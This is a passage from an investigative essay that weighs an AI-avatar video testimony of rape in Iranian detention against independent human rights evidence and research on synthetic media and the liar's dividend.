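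Not yet believing a story is also different from believing it is a lie. A newspaper that declines to report Maral's account as fact until someone has checked it does not wrong her, and it avoids helping to build support for a war on the strength of one unverified video. A commentator who calls the account deceitful is making a claim of her own about a woman who may be real and may be reading the comments. Presuming deceit also does wider harm, because every government accused of atrocities would like the public to do the same. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) describes generative AI as a chance for all sides in a war to replace documented reality with permanent doubt.

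Johnstone never says what would count as "proven otherwise". Proof that any member of the public could inspect would have to include Maral's name, and publishing it would expose her to the men she accuses. If Maral could overturn the presumption only by putting herself in danger, it would stay in place even if she were telling the truth. Johnstone might accept less, such as confirmation from an investigator with no stake in the war who had spoken to Maral in private. The company could have answered much of the criticism in April by naming such an investigator.

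## The human rights researchers' case: synthetic images make real abuses easier to deny

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS and Afsaneh Rigot, who founded a group that works for human rights in the design of technology, argue that when people use AI material to present real crimes, the crimes begin to look made up and the perpetrators can deny them more easily. Their objection would apply even if an investigator confirmed every word of Maral's account, and it doesn't depend on who made the images or why.

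Neither Alimardani nor Rigot mentions Generative AI for Good in the two articles that set out the case. Alimardani published hers on 24 April, while the accusations against the company were spreading, but her subject was President Trump's collage. The article she wrote with Rigot in July covers Iran, Gaza and Ethiopia, among other places. They have not applied their argument to Maral's video themselves. Doing so needs some care, because in many of their examples somebody passed a fake off as real, whereas the organisers of Maral's testimony said that her face was artificial.

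### The eight women in Trump's collage

Eyal Yakoby posted the collage on 20 April and claimed that Iran was preparing to hang all eight women. Trump shared it the next morning, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad, and told Iran's leaders that releasing the women would be a great start to the talks. The White House repeated his message on X, and the State Department posted it in Persian on Instagram. Alimardani found no sign that any of them had checked the claim.

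Most of the women were not facing execution. Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group in Oslo, went through the cases for a fact-check, *Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution* (Payne, 2026). Together with Alimardani's article and a Euronews investigation, Paternoster's *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters* (2026), it gives this picture of what rights groups knew in late April:

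- Bita Hemmati: A revolutionary court in Tehran had sentenced her to death, along with her husband and two other men.
- Mahboubeh Shabani, 33: She was in prison in Mashhad, reportedly on a capital charge, for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle.
- Diana Taherabadi: She was 15 when security forces took her from her home in Karaj. They had threatened her with a death sentence.
- Ghazal Ghalandari, 16: Security forces arrested her in Yasuj in January, and rights groups had heard nothing certain since.
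- Ensieh Nejati: She was probably still in detention after her arrest in Darab on 10 January, with no confirmed death sentence.
- Panah Movahedi, 24: A professional kickboxer, she disappeared during a protest in Tehran on 9 January.
- Venus Hosseinnejad, 28: She belongs to the Baha'i religious minority. The authorities had forced her to confess on television, and she was now out on bail.
- Golnaz Naraghi, 37: An emergency doctor, she was also out on bail.

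Iran's judiciary responded the same day through its news agency, Mizan, which called Trump's post fabricated and said that none of the women had been sentenced to death, that some were already free and that the others faced prison at most. The judiciary was right that Trump's claim was false, but it was wrong about Hemmati, who had been sentenced to death. In January state media had broadcast her confession to throwing a concrete block at a member of the security forces. Iran Human Rights' *Bita Hemati* (2026) calls the confession forced and says that the head of the judiciary was present. On 22 May, Hengaw's *Iran’s Supreme Court overturns death sentences of Bita Hemmati* (2026) reported that the court had overturned her sentence and sent her case back for retrial. No verdict from the retrial is publicly known.

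On 22 April Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions at his request, and that four of the women would be released immediately and four would serve a month in prison. Alimardani could not trace those numbers to any court, reporter or rights group.

By then, people online were also spreading a different denial, claiming that the women did not exist. One X user found it hilarious that Trump was begging for the lives of "8 AI-generated women", and accounts linked to Iran passed the rumour on. According to The Mary Sue, the Iranian embassy in South Africa congratulated Trump on saving eight AI-generated people. The embassy also posted its own grid of eight women in hijab, made with AI and labelled as such, with a caption saying that Iran would execute these girls tomorrow and thanking ChatGPT. The account of Iran's embassy in Sierra Leone insisted that four of the women had been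 free for weeks and that the others were in custody awaiting trial. This contradicted the other embassy's claim that the women were not real, but people who wanted to dismiss the story could use either version.

Alimardani blames the episode on both the false claim about executions and the altered pictures. The false claim probably did more damage. According to Paternoster, Mizan's reply disputed the alleged sentences and did not mention AI, so the judiciary could have issued the same denial if unaltered photographs had carried the same caption. The retouching mattered mainly to the second denial, because it made real prisoners look AI-generated and made the embassy's joke possible.

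### Enhancement, generation and the avatar

Alimardani inferred the AI retouching from the collage's black backgrounds, smoothed skin and beauty-filter look, but fact-checkers at Snopes could not establish whether AI or ordinary editing software had altered the images.

AI enhancement starts with a photograph of a real person. The software may sharpen it, smooth it or replace the background, but an investigator who finds the original can see what changed. AI generation can start with only a written instruction and produce a face that belongs to no real person. For Alimardani, this difference determines whether a picture has any verifiable connection to a real person's life. The difference is getting harder to see because standard photo software now includes AI retouching, and more and more authentic pictures carry traces of it.

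A photographer accused of generating an image can at least show the original. Erfan Kouchari, who works for a state-affiliated Iranian news service, took pictures after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user declared them "very likely all AI-generated" and posted coloured "heatmaps" as proof. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps to two specialists, who did not recognise them as normal forensic output. One thought that AI had generated the heatmaps. Kouchari put his unedited and edited photographs side by side, and both showed the same three people in the same positions. A second photographer had also captured the scene seconds later from another angle. Kouchari predicted that his comparison would convince nobody who wanted the pictures to be fake, and he later deleted it.

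Maral's avatar fits neither category well. The face is generated, the words are supposedly hers, and the voice may be a recording of her that software has altered. Viewers would learn very little from a single "AI" label. In its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025), WITNESS asks the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, for labels that distinguish AI-generated, AI-modified and AI-assisted material. Maral's video would need separate descriptions of the face, voice and words.

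How the producers animated the face also matters. Some avatars follow a video of the real speaker, so the figure on screen hesitates or looks away when the speaker did. Others are animated from sound or text alone, with expressions that software predicts for a woman telling this story. Kayhan Life's account of Maral's video doesn't make clear which method the company used. If it used only sound or text, any viewers moved by her expression were responding to one that software generated.

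Maral cannot answer doubters as Kouchari did, because publishing the original would reveal who she is. Even people who can show themselves struggle to prove they are real. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the writing on his blanket looked garbled, but it was only the misspelled English common on cheap textiles. He spent hours insisting that he was real, which he could at least do under his own name.

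### How the liar's dividend works

In 2018 researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers get when the existence of fakes lets them dismiss real evidence as fake. In Iran it begins with a shortage of evidence that the government creates. During the January 2026 crackdown, guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had pictures of the protests. Contacts in Shiraz sent Alimardani photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because it was too dangerous to raise the phone any higher.

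People abroad who want the world to see the violence then fill the gap, some of them with fabrications. On 9 April Yakoby posted an image that he presented as the aftermath of the January killings. Within hours, BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh identified it as AI-generated from its nonsensical Persian shop signs and anatomical errors in the bodies, and Yakoby deleted it. Once a fake like this is exposed, the government can present it as typical of all the evidence against it. Witnesses and families then have to prove that their own material is genuine. They may succeed, but checking takes time, and many people will have formed an opinion before the result arrives. Alimardani and Rigot call this delay an "interval of doubt", and they argue that a lie only needs to create one to succeed.

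The Iranian judiciary went through these steps with an AI-generated video from Iran International, a Persian-language opposition channel based abroad. The video purported to show guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guards base for use as human shields. The judiciary issued a formal statement that correctly called the video a fabrication, then used the fake to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners more generally as enemy psychological warfare. The channel quietly took the video down. This is the researchers' strongest example for Maral's case, because the judiciary used a fake about prisoners to discredit everyone else reporting abuses from Iranian prisons.

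Iran's opponents have used the same tactic against evidence that embarrassed their own side. On 28 February American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Bereaved parents had to insist that their children's deaths were real to people who at other times urged the world to believe Iranian victims.

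The Iranian state made this denial easier. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Google's detection tool identified as made with Google's own AI. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the regime had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that exposing the fakes had helped people who denied the bombing altogether. If Maral's account is true, her video also illustrates a real crime with artificial imagery. Unlike the regime, her organisers disclosed this, but the disclosure reaches only viewers who see it along with the film.

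WITNESS has tried to measure how often people wrongly doubt authentic material, using cases from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a team of specialists who assess suspected AI content from conflicts and political crises. In its December 2025 submission, the group wrote that people had publicly dismissed as AI-generated roughly a third of the genuine videos in the team's recent cases, although nothing in them pointed to manipulation. WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, used a different measure in an interview published by the group (2026), saying that a third of all the team's cases involve the liar's dividend or flat denial that an event happened. Neither figure comes with a case count. Both also describe material that somebody had already found suspicious enough to send to specialists, so they don't mean that the public disbelieves a third of all real footage.

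The effect on ordinary viewers is less well established. Alimardani argues that audiences who see real and synthetic material side by side stop trying to tell them apart and withdraw. Her example is a single reply on X from someone who saw authentic footage of Iranian casualties and wrote that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything". The reaction is believable, but one reply doesn't show how common it is.

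No Iranian official or state outlet is known to have cited the April reports about Generative AI for Good to dismiss allegations of rape. Nor is there any sign that Tehran took up Quds News Network's attempt to link the company to the eight women. Harm to other Iranian survivors is therefore a risk implied by the researchers' argument that nobody has documented so far. The Iranian government doesn't need Maral's avatar to deny rapes. As Alimardani and Rigot acknowledge, it was calling evidence of its violence a foreign fabrication long before generative AI. But an avatar could make that denial more persuasive to people abroad who would otherwise be inclined to believe the women.

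The April coverage may already be an example of what the researchers fear. Within seven weeks of the video's release, people were reading about "entirely imagined women". If Maral exists, people who had no wish to help the Iranian government treated her as imaginary because of the AI technique meant to protect her.

### Whether survivors would otherwise stay silent

The company's defenders can reply that avoiding synthetic faces altogether would protect the credibility of evidence but endanger the people who give it. Iran's Supreme Court has confirmed a death sentence against Sevda Ebrahimi, a 32-year-old video blogger from Bandar Abbas. The accusations against her included sending a photograph of a missile impact site to Persian-language media abroad, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *Iranian woman blogger sentenced to death after sharing photo* (2026). The Human Rights Activists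 News Agency counts at least eight women under sentence of death on political and security charges. A woman who accused government forces of gang rape under her own name would have little reason to expect more lenient treatment.

WITNESS largely agrees with this reply. At a workshop that WITNESS (2023) describes, participants repeatedly suggested AI avatars as a way to protect whistleblowers and activists while still connecting with an audience. One model for this was the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used AI to replace its interviewees' faces. In guidance for human rights groups, anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) accept avatars and cloned voices for hiding a speaker's identity, provided that the speaker gives informed consent, the audience can easily tell what AI has changed, and nobody can reverse the disguise. Alimardani and Rigot themselves call for stronger protection of anonymity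 online. They object to careless and deceptive uses of AI, not to all synthetic faces.

Two conditions in the same guidance are harder for Generative AI for Good to meet. One is that AI must not edit a survivor's words or change their tone on its own. The synthetic English voices that The JC described could easily contain a mistranslated phrase or a misplaced sob, so someone who understands both English and the survivor's language would need to check them.

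The other condition concerns people who never agreed to take part. Anlen and Vazquez Llorente ask large organisations to consider whether their use of AI will make life harder for small local groups, whose footage governments already attack as fake. Maral can consent to a risk to herself, but not on behalf of a woman who later shows a blurred video to viewers who have learned to expect avatars from Tel Aviv. The company could reduce that risk, though not remove it, by making its methods plain.

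Amnesty International faced the same objection in 2023. Its Norwegian branch marked the anniversary of protests in Colombia with AI-generated scenes of police violence, and said it wanted to keep vulnerable protesters anonymous. Gizmodo reported that experts feared this would damage the credibility of advocacy groups. Amnesty had a weaker excuse than Generative AI for Good, because photographers had covered the protests and it could have blurred the faces in real pictures. WITNESS's guidance rules out generating people and events where real footage is available. Maral says she was assaulted in a room full of captors, and no footage of the assault is known to exist.

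### What the researchers recommend

Alimardani and Rigot would put effort into helping people record abuses safely, because they don't expect hunting down fakes one at a time to succeed. Apps such as Proofmode and Tella let witnesses encrypt what they film and control the identifying data attached to it, while messaging apps such as Briar can keep working when a government cuts the internet. Archives with copies in several places protect the material if someone seizes a phone or attacks a server. Alimardani and Rigot also value slow documentation, such as the Human Rights Activists News Agency's 1,350-page record of the January crackdown, which lists people by name.

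They also propose that media carry provenance, a record of its origin and any changes, from the moment of recording, and that platforms be made to preserve it. Meta's Oversight Board made a similar recommendation in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, calling on the company to give users details about the origin of media on a large scale. Detection software is a poor substitute, since Gregory puts its accuracy at 85 to 90 per cent at best, and it is less reliable on lower-quality clips in less widely spoken languages. He advises human rights groups to be open about what they don't know, because opponents will use any mistake against them.

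WITNESS insists that provenance records should not tie a film to a person's identity, so a record for a testimony like Maral's would have to work without identifying her. It could show that software generated the face and altered the voice, and that the film is based on a recording of a human speaker. It would not establish that the speaker was telling the truth. Viewers might never see the record, because platforms often strip this information out when someone uploads a film. An explanation at the start of the film can also be lost when someone cuts a short clip. A label inside the picture, visible throughout the video and specific about the face, the voice and the words, would be harder to lose.

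## What independent evidence says about sexual violence by Iranian forces

Investigators with no connection to Generative AI for Good began collecting accounts of rape in Iranian detention three years before Maral's video came out. Their evidence is strongest for the 2022 protests and much less complete for January 2026, when Maral says her captors attacked her.

### The protests of 2022

The most detailed study is Amnesty International's *They violently raped me* (2023), about people whom security forces detained during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. It documents 45 survivors of sexual violence, from 17 of Iran's 31 provinces. The testimony also came from 45 people, but some of them were relatives, therapists or fellow detainees. The survivors were 26 men, 12 women, six boys and a girl. State agents raped 16 of them, including four women and two men who were each raped by several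 agents.

Amnesty publicly called for information and spoke to people who were willing to talk, so its sample can't show how common rape was. It held 42 interviews in Persian over secure connections, 35 of them with people still in Iran, and received three written statements. Only five of the 16 rape survivors gave their own accounts. For the others, Amnesty relied on family members, mental health professionals who had treated them and, in one case, a man who said agents had raped another protester beside him. It obtained photographs of injuries to nine of the 45 survivors, and medical records that supported the accounts of five. It excluded another 15 reported cases from its total because it had too few details.

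Some of the evidence comes from a leaked Iranian state document. In October 2022, Tehran's deputy prosecutor wrote about two young women who had accused two Revolutionary Guards of rape. He advised officials to classify the case as "completely secret" and close it over time. Iran International published the document in February 2023. The channel later used a fake prison video, which is a reason not to rely on it alone, but Amnesty reviewed the document and treated it as genuine.

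Amnesty had investigated the torture of protesters in the years before 2022 without hearing of extensive rape in detention. This time, 45 of the 84 testimonies it collected about the treatment of detainees included sexual violence.

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission on Iran in November 2022. The mission's first report, in March 2024, concluded that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, and the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat quotes it as including rape and other sexual violence among them. A year later, in *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the mission reaffirmed its general finding of crimes against humanity. The mission uses the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, as did the UN team that examined sexual violence on 7 October, so anyone who relies on one of these UN conclusions has little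 reason to dismiss the other.

After the 2022 protests, Human Rights Watch's Iran researcher Nahid Naghshbandi said that security forces used rape and torture to force false confessions from detainees and to stigmatise ethnic minorities (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

The Iranian government has mostly responded by denying responsibility and keeping investigators out. It refused to let the UN mission into the country and set up its own committees, whose methods and findings it kept secret. Before publishing, Amnesty sent its findings to the president, the head of the judiciary and three other officials, and got no reply. Only three of the 45 survivors made formal complaints after their release. A senior agent told one of the three, a boy, that he had mistaken a body search for sexual violence.

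A few survivors have confronted the government in public. *Voices of Iran* (2025), by Justice Rapid Response, which supplies experts to the UN mission, describes a group who went to Geneva and heard Iranian officials deny the abuses. One of them, Kosar, had survived sexual violence after her arrest in 2022, and an agent later shot her at a protest. She now campaigns for people who have lost their sight. Another survivor, Behnaz, told the organisation that speaking publicly was dangerous.

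### How many people the state killed and arrested in January 2026

On 21 January an Iranian state foundation put the death toll at 3,117, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. The Human Rights Activists News Agency had verified more than twice as many deaths by mid-February. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), by the UN mission on Iran, repeats the agency's estimate of more than 7,000 rather than providing a separate count. The mission said that the communications blackout and Iran's refusal to let it into the country had prevented a precise estimate, but that its preliminary inquiries pointed to killing on a "staggering scale".

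Estimates of arrests differ even more, partly because they measure different things. State media had confirmed 3,000 arrests by 29 January, when Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests* (2026) estimated that the authorities had detained at least 40,000 people. The Revolutionary Guards' intelligence service reported that at least 11,000 people had been summoned, and by 17 February the judiciary had referred 10,538 for prosecution. The news agency had counted more than 53,000 arrests by mid-February. A woman held in an unregistered building for a week and then released might not appear in any of the official totals.

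The UN mission reported again in September. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which reprints a UN news story, the mission found that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province, including at least 221 children, and had arbitrarily detained tens of thousands. It also found that the state had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests after summary trials. The mission concluded that many of the violations were crimes against humanity, including murder, imprisonment and torture. The news story does not mention rape, but such a short summary could easily leave it out.

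### Sexual violence during and after the crackdown

The clearest individual case comes from the northern city of Rasht. On 9 January, agents raided the home of a protester, Amirhossein Ghaderzadeh, and stripped him and his two sisters, one of them 14, to look for pellet wounds that would show they had been at a protest. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) documented the raid two weeks later. Amnesty counts forced nudity as sexual violence, but this is a different crime from the one Maral describes, and it happened in a family home.

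Amnesty had also heard from informed sources that agents were committing sexual violence in detention. It gave no details of those cases and mentioned rape only as an abuse from earlier crackdowns that it feared would happen again. During the blackout, its researchers had spoken to two people in Iran and 13 outside the country.

On 31 January, Hengaw, a Norway-based group that documents abuses in Iran, published fuller accounts from former detainees, who described sexual abuse and threats of gang rape, in *Iranian authorities use mock executions and sexual violence to force confessions* (2026). One said that guards had ordered them to undress, then blindfolded and touched them, and had said that the detainee was "permissible" to the guards. On 8 February, Hengaw (2026) reported severe sexual violence against female detainees, again based on interviews with several people who had recently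 left custody. According to The New Region, Hengaw warned around the same time that such violence was widespread and that several of the people it had interviewed wanted to end their lives.

Hengaw withholds its witnesses' names, so outsiders cannot question them, just as they cannot question Maral. But Hengaw interviewed several former detainees and compared their accounts, whereas the film presents one woman.

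Human Rights Watch (2026) said on 24 February that it had documented cases of torture that included sexual and gender-based violence, and that it believed these cases were a fraction of the true number. That term covers rape and many other acts, so the statement is better evidence of the general pattern than of any particular act.

In March the UN mission said only that allegations of gender-based violence had emerged. Its more than 400 interviews also covered executions, the war of June 2025 and the general treatment of women. For gender-based violence against the January protesters, its *Consolidated findings* cites a single article by the Kurdistan Human Rights Network, dated 6 January, two days before the worst killing began. For several months the mission had about a fifth of its staff, and for five months it had no interpreter between English and Persian. Its caution is therefore weak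 evidence that little gender-based violence had occurred.

Other reports still need confirmation from someone independent:

- **Hospital workers in Tehran:** Iran International reported that agents tortured and gang-raped medical staff who had treated protesters, and it gave the accounts of two employees of a heart hospital. The Algemeiner's *New Reports Expose Iran's Shocking Use of Rape, Torture to Crush Protests*, from a strongly pro-Israel American newspaper, repeats the story. The UN mission has since found that security forces arrested some health workers, which supports the setting but not the rapes.
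- **Detainees in Kermanshah:** Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language outlet based in Amsterdam, wrote that security forces had sexually abused detainees, including a 16-year-old, while moving them. It presents this as part of a documented pattern but uses the word "reportedly" for the incident itself.

Counting articles would exaggerate the evidence because outlets repeat one another's stories. For instance, Radio Zamaneh also reports the Rasht raid, which is still a single case.

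In September Amnesty published a new finding that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity in 2022, including rape. AFP's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026) reports that Amnesty saw the "same hallmarks" in the 2026 crackdown, on an even wider scale. This judgement is about the crackdown as a whole and doesn't include a count of rapes.

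After the Human Rights Council ordered an urgent investigation on 23 January, Iran's diplomats called its resolution "politicized" and said Iran had its own robust mechanisms, according to The Times of Israel's *UN rights body condemns Iran's 'brutal repression' of protests, mandates probe* (2026). The *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) says that Iran had answered 12 of the mission's 44 requests for information since 2022 but had never provided the underlying medical or judicial records. The government had also sent the mission's members a written threat. When the members raised this, Iranian diplomats attributed it to a difference in cultural perceptions.

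### How Maral's details compare

No investigator outside the project appears to have said publicly that they met Maral, so the record can help show only whether Iranian forces have committed the kind of abuse she describes.

The van and the unidentified room fit the independent evidence well. Amnesty found that in 2022 agents forced people into vehicles and took some of them to apartments, warehouses and schools that the state was using as secret jails. Hengaw's interviewees described the same practice in January 2026, saying that security forces arrested protesters in groups, took men and women together to unknown residential buildings, and separated them later.

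The length of the ordeal also has a precedent. A mental health professional told Amnesty that plain-clothes agents held a woman, whom Amnesty calls Fatemeh, for two weeks in what seemed to be a classroom and raped her several times. Survivors in both 2022 and 2026 spoke of wanting to die afterwards, as Maral does.

The evidence for a simultaneous assault on a group of women is weaker. Three of Amnesty's witnesses, from three provinces, said they saw agents commit sexual violence against groups of up to 50 detainees. But the term "sexual violence" includes stripping and groping, and Amnesty's summary of the gang rapes describes attacks on one person or, in one case, two. If Maral's account is accurate, her group suffered worse than anything Amnesty documented in detail.

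The words she attributes to her attackers are believable. "You are lawful to me" is close to "permissible", the word Hengaw's witness remembered, and both may translate the same Persian expression. "War booty" is more extreme, but on 10 January Iran's prosecutor general had declared all the protesters guilty of "enmity against God", which Iranian law defines as taking up arms to spread fear. Guards who believed him could have regarded the women as captured enemies.

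Her description of the men raises the most questions. Amnesty names the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, the intelligence ministry and several branches of the police as responsible for the abuses of 2022. The UN mission also lists Iranian forces in its account of the January deployments. These accounts don't mention foreign fighters or rule them out, and a detainee may see people whom a witness on the street does not.

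The Arabic doesn't fit the Fatemiyoun well. Most of the militia's recruits are Afghan Hazaras who speak Dari, a variety of Persian that Iranians can usually follow. Some may have picked up Arabic while fighting in Syria, but Arabic speakers would more likely be, for example, Iraqis or members of Iran's Arab minority. It's also possible that the men in the room came from several groups and that Maral, or whoever edited her account, used one name for all of them.

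Kayhan Life reports that she only later came to believe the men belonged to the Fatemiyoun, which suggests that she inferred it afterwards or got the idea from someone else. The organisers describe her account as one of "systematic" sexual violence by security forces and "foreign militias". They should have kept her uncertainty about the militia instead of presenting her belief as something closer to fact. Her account of a week in one place also can't by itself show that the violence was systematic across the country.

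Kayhan Life's summary of Maral's testimony also doesn't mention an interrogation. The detainees who spoke to Hengaw describe sexual abuse mainly as a way to extract confessions, and Naghshbandi said the same about 2022. Amnesty found that agents also used it to punish and humiliate people, so an account without an interrogation doesn't contradict the other evidence. Kayhan Life may also have left out an interrogation that Maral described in the video.

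Maral remembers intense gunfire, which suggests that she was arrested between 8 and 10 January, when security forces were firing on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns, according to witnesses who spoke to the UN mission. If her captors released her about a week later, she had roughly seven weeks until the video came out. In that time she attempted suicide twice, came into contact with the project despite severe internet restrictions, and gave her testimony, which the company made into a film. Hengaw had interviewed released detainees by the end of January, so it was possible to collect testimony that quickly. But Amnesty spent more than seven months gathering its testimony about 2022. Seven weeks would have left little time to check Maral's account, or to make sure that a woman in her condition was ready to publish it.

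### From the pattern to one woman

The record makes it likely that women with experiences like Maral's exist. By 31 January Hengaw had verified the identities of 1,000 detainees, 120 of them women. If women made up the same share of the roughly 53,000 people arrested, more than 6,000 women were arrested. If agents raped even one in a hundred of them, that would be more than 60 women. Both assumptions are guesses, and the people Hengaw identified are not a random sample, but a film-maker would have needed to find only one genuine witness.

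Anyone writing a script could have read the same record. Hengaw's description of group arrests, secret buildings and guards who called a detainee "permissible" had been online for five weeks when the video appeared. A real survivor's account would match that description, but so would one invented by someone who had read it, so the details that match best are of little use for telling the two apart.

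A detail in Maral's testimony would be stronger evidence if it was not public when she recorded it and another witness later confirmed it without having seen the film. The Arabic-speaking men, who now raise the most doubt about her account, could be such a detail. If a woman from the same place independently remembered them, that would be good evidence for Maral's account. Such a witness may exist, because the account implies at least six other people were in her group. But opponents of the government also made claims about Arab fighters during earlier protests, so the two accounts would need to match on something more specific than a rumour both women could have heard.

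Doubts about the video don't weaken the case against the Iranian forces. The independent reports can't have relied on Maral, because their evidence was gathered before the video came out. Amnesty published its study of 2022 more than two years earlier, and Hengaw and Human Rights Watch had already reported on the January detainees. The UN mission's findings of March 2026 rest on investigations that ended on 18 February, almost three weeks before the video's release. Even if someone did invent Maral, the Iranian government would still have to explain the medical records of five survivors and its own prosecutor's advice to keep a rape complaint secret.

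## Whether a testimony with an AI-generated face can be checked

Evidence about Iranian prisons can't link Maral's story to a particular woman. That link has to come from the film or the material behind it. The film alone gives an outsider very little evidence for it. An original recording could give an investigator much more, if the company kept one and let the investigator hear it.

### How such a film is made

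Generative AI for Good has described its method only in general terms, so outsiders have to infer several steps from press reports and from how such software usually works.

The process starts with an interview. The JC calls the testimonies authentic and first-person, but it doesn't name the interviewers or say whether survivors speak on camera, over the phone or in writing. Given the internet restrictions in Iran this year, Maral may have been able to send only voice messages.

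Somebody then has to cut the interview, because a full account of a week of assaults and their aftermath would run much longer than a short film. In Kayhan Life's summary, Maral's testimony ends with her saying that an Iranian woman may decide ten times to end her life, "but she rises again". She may well have finished there, or an editor looking for a strong last line could have moved it to the end. Only a full transcript would show which.

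Reports differ on how the company makes the faces. Kayhan Life writes that the organisers recreated Maral's appearance, though presumably with a different face, since a faithful copy would not disguise her. The Jerusalem Post, covering the project's launch in Geneva, reported that AI altered the faces of five survivors, which suggests that the makers began with video of them. The JC uses the word "avatars", which can be made without filming anyone. The company's first campaign animated still photographs, so it would already have known how to animate an invented portrait.

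To make the lips move, software divides the soundtrack into very short slices, predicts the mouth shape for each one and redraws the lower face frame by frame. More elaborate systems also predict blinks, head movements and expressions. The process is the same whoever wrote the words. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took the faces of real influencers, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips so that they appeared to read scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The accounts posted 3,201 such videos, which drew 22.1 million views. The influencers had never said those words, whereas the makers of Maral's video claim that its words are real and that the face belongs to no real person.

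Finally, the producers add a voice and, according to The JC, footage from conflict areas. A caption giving the place and date of each clip would let viewers check the footage without any risk to the survivor. The coverage doesn't mention such captions.

### Whose voice it is

Johnstone reproduces the promise of a "real voice" from The Canary, and Kayhan Life repeats it for Maral. That promise conflicts with the AI-generated voices that The JC and Leibowitz describe. Ynet's report on the Geneva launch went further and said the company's system masks "voices, faces and speech patterns".

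These descriptions could all be accurate if the method varies from film to film. A producer can keep the original voice and add subtitles. Voice conversion replaces the sound of the speaker's voice but keeps her timing, pauses and intonation. In dubbing, software or a translator turns her words into English, and a synthetic voice speaks them. Maral could have spoken Persian in her own voice with subtitles, while the films shown to diplomats in Geneva had English dubbing. Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech's remark in April that the voice is real "sometimes" supports this explanation. So does her comment to The JC that the company keeps its films "as close to the real deal as possible" while protecting people, since some survivors are in more danger than others.

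An unaltered voice would have put Maral in severe danger, because relatives, neighbours or colleagues could recognise it within seconds and Iran's security services could compare it with recordings of phone calls. A converted voice would be safer, but researchers have found that an attacker who knows the conversion method can sometimes still link a disguised recording to the speaker. The disguise protects her mainly from people who weren't there, because her story may also give her away. The men who held seven or eight women in a room, one of whom pleaded that she was married, might remember who the others were.

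Maral's unaltered voice would be worth more as evidence than an altered one. Persian speakers could listen for her accent and hesitations, and an investigator could compare the voice with a known recording of her. Voice conversion removes most of this information, and dubbing removes nearly all of it and adds the risk of mistranslation. If the company altered her voice, it made the responsible choice, but it should not have let viewers believe they were hearing her real one. The company could say in one line under each film whether the voice is original, converted or dubbed, without helping anyone who is trying to find the speaker.

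### A blur, a borrowed face and an avatar

Film-makers have other ways to hide a witness, and the choice affects how much is left to check.

| Form | What a viewer can see or hear | What the original recording would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred interview | A body, gestures, a room and often an altered voice | The speaker's face and unaltered voice | A blur also hides the flaws of a generated figure |
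| Filmed interview with a replaced face | The same, plus expressions that follow the speaker's own | A frame-by-frame comparison with the film | Viewers may take the new face for the speaker's |
| Fully generated avatar | The words, and the voice if nobody altered it | Evidence that someone spoke the words, and of any cuts | Nothing in the picture depends on a real person |

Blurred interviews deserve less trust than they usually get, because anyone who can generate a convincing face can more easily generate a silhouetted figure. Audiences accept the blur largely because they know it from television and assume that a broadcaster has met the person behind it.

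*Welcome to Chechnya*, David France's 2020 documentary, is the best argument for replacing faces. It follows activists who smuggled gay and lesbian people out of Chechnya, a Russian republic where security forces were detaining and torturing them. France's effects team filmed volunteers and used AI to lay their faces over those of 23 people in hiding. The new faces kept the original expressions, so viewers could still see when a man wept. A notice told viewers that faces had been replaced, and the team left the edges of the new faces slightly soft as a reminder.

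The film was believable less because of the faces than because France followed his subjects through safe houses and across borders, and the activists who ran the escapes appeared undisguised under their own names. One survivor, Maxim Lapunov, also went public, and in the film his disguise dissolves to show his face. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour over his detention and torture. Maral's video has no equivalent of the activists, because nobody has said publicly, under their own name, that they sat with her while she told her story.

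Generative AI for Good couldn't have filmed Maral in Iran, but it could have asked her to record herself and then replaced her face. The Jerusalem Post's wording suggests that it may do this for some survivors. The expressions in the video would then have been Maral's own, but she would have had to make and send a recording that could have endangered her if anyone intercepted it. Audio alone might have been the better choice, even though it left less to check.

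Amnesty International's 2023 images of the Colombian protests were not based on any particular witness. They carried a small notice that AI had made them, and photographers soon spotted a Colombian flag with its stripes in the wrong order and out-of-date police uniforms. Amnesty took the images down, saying it didn't want the criticism to distract from the victims. Its researchers had thorough evidence of police violence in Colombia, but even with the notice, nobody could trace a picture of an invented protester to that evidence.

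The Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn kept the connection between its AI images and the witness statements they were based on, so a sceptic can at least ask the firm about a statement. The firm commissioned 134 images of life in Australia's offshore detention camps, according to ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories*. One survivor describes watching a fellow refugee set himself on fire, and one image shows a burning body on gravel.

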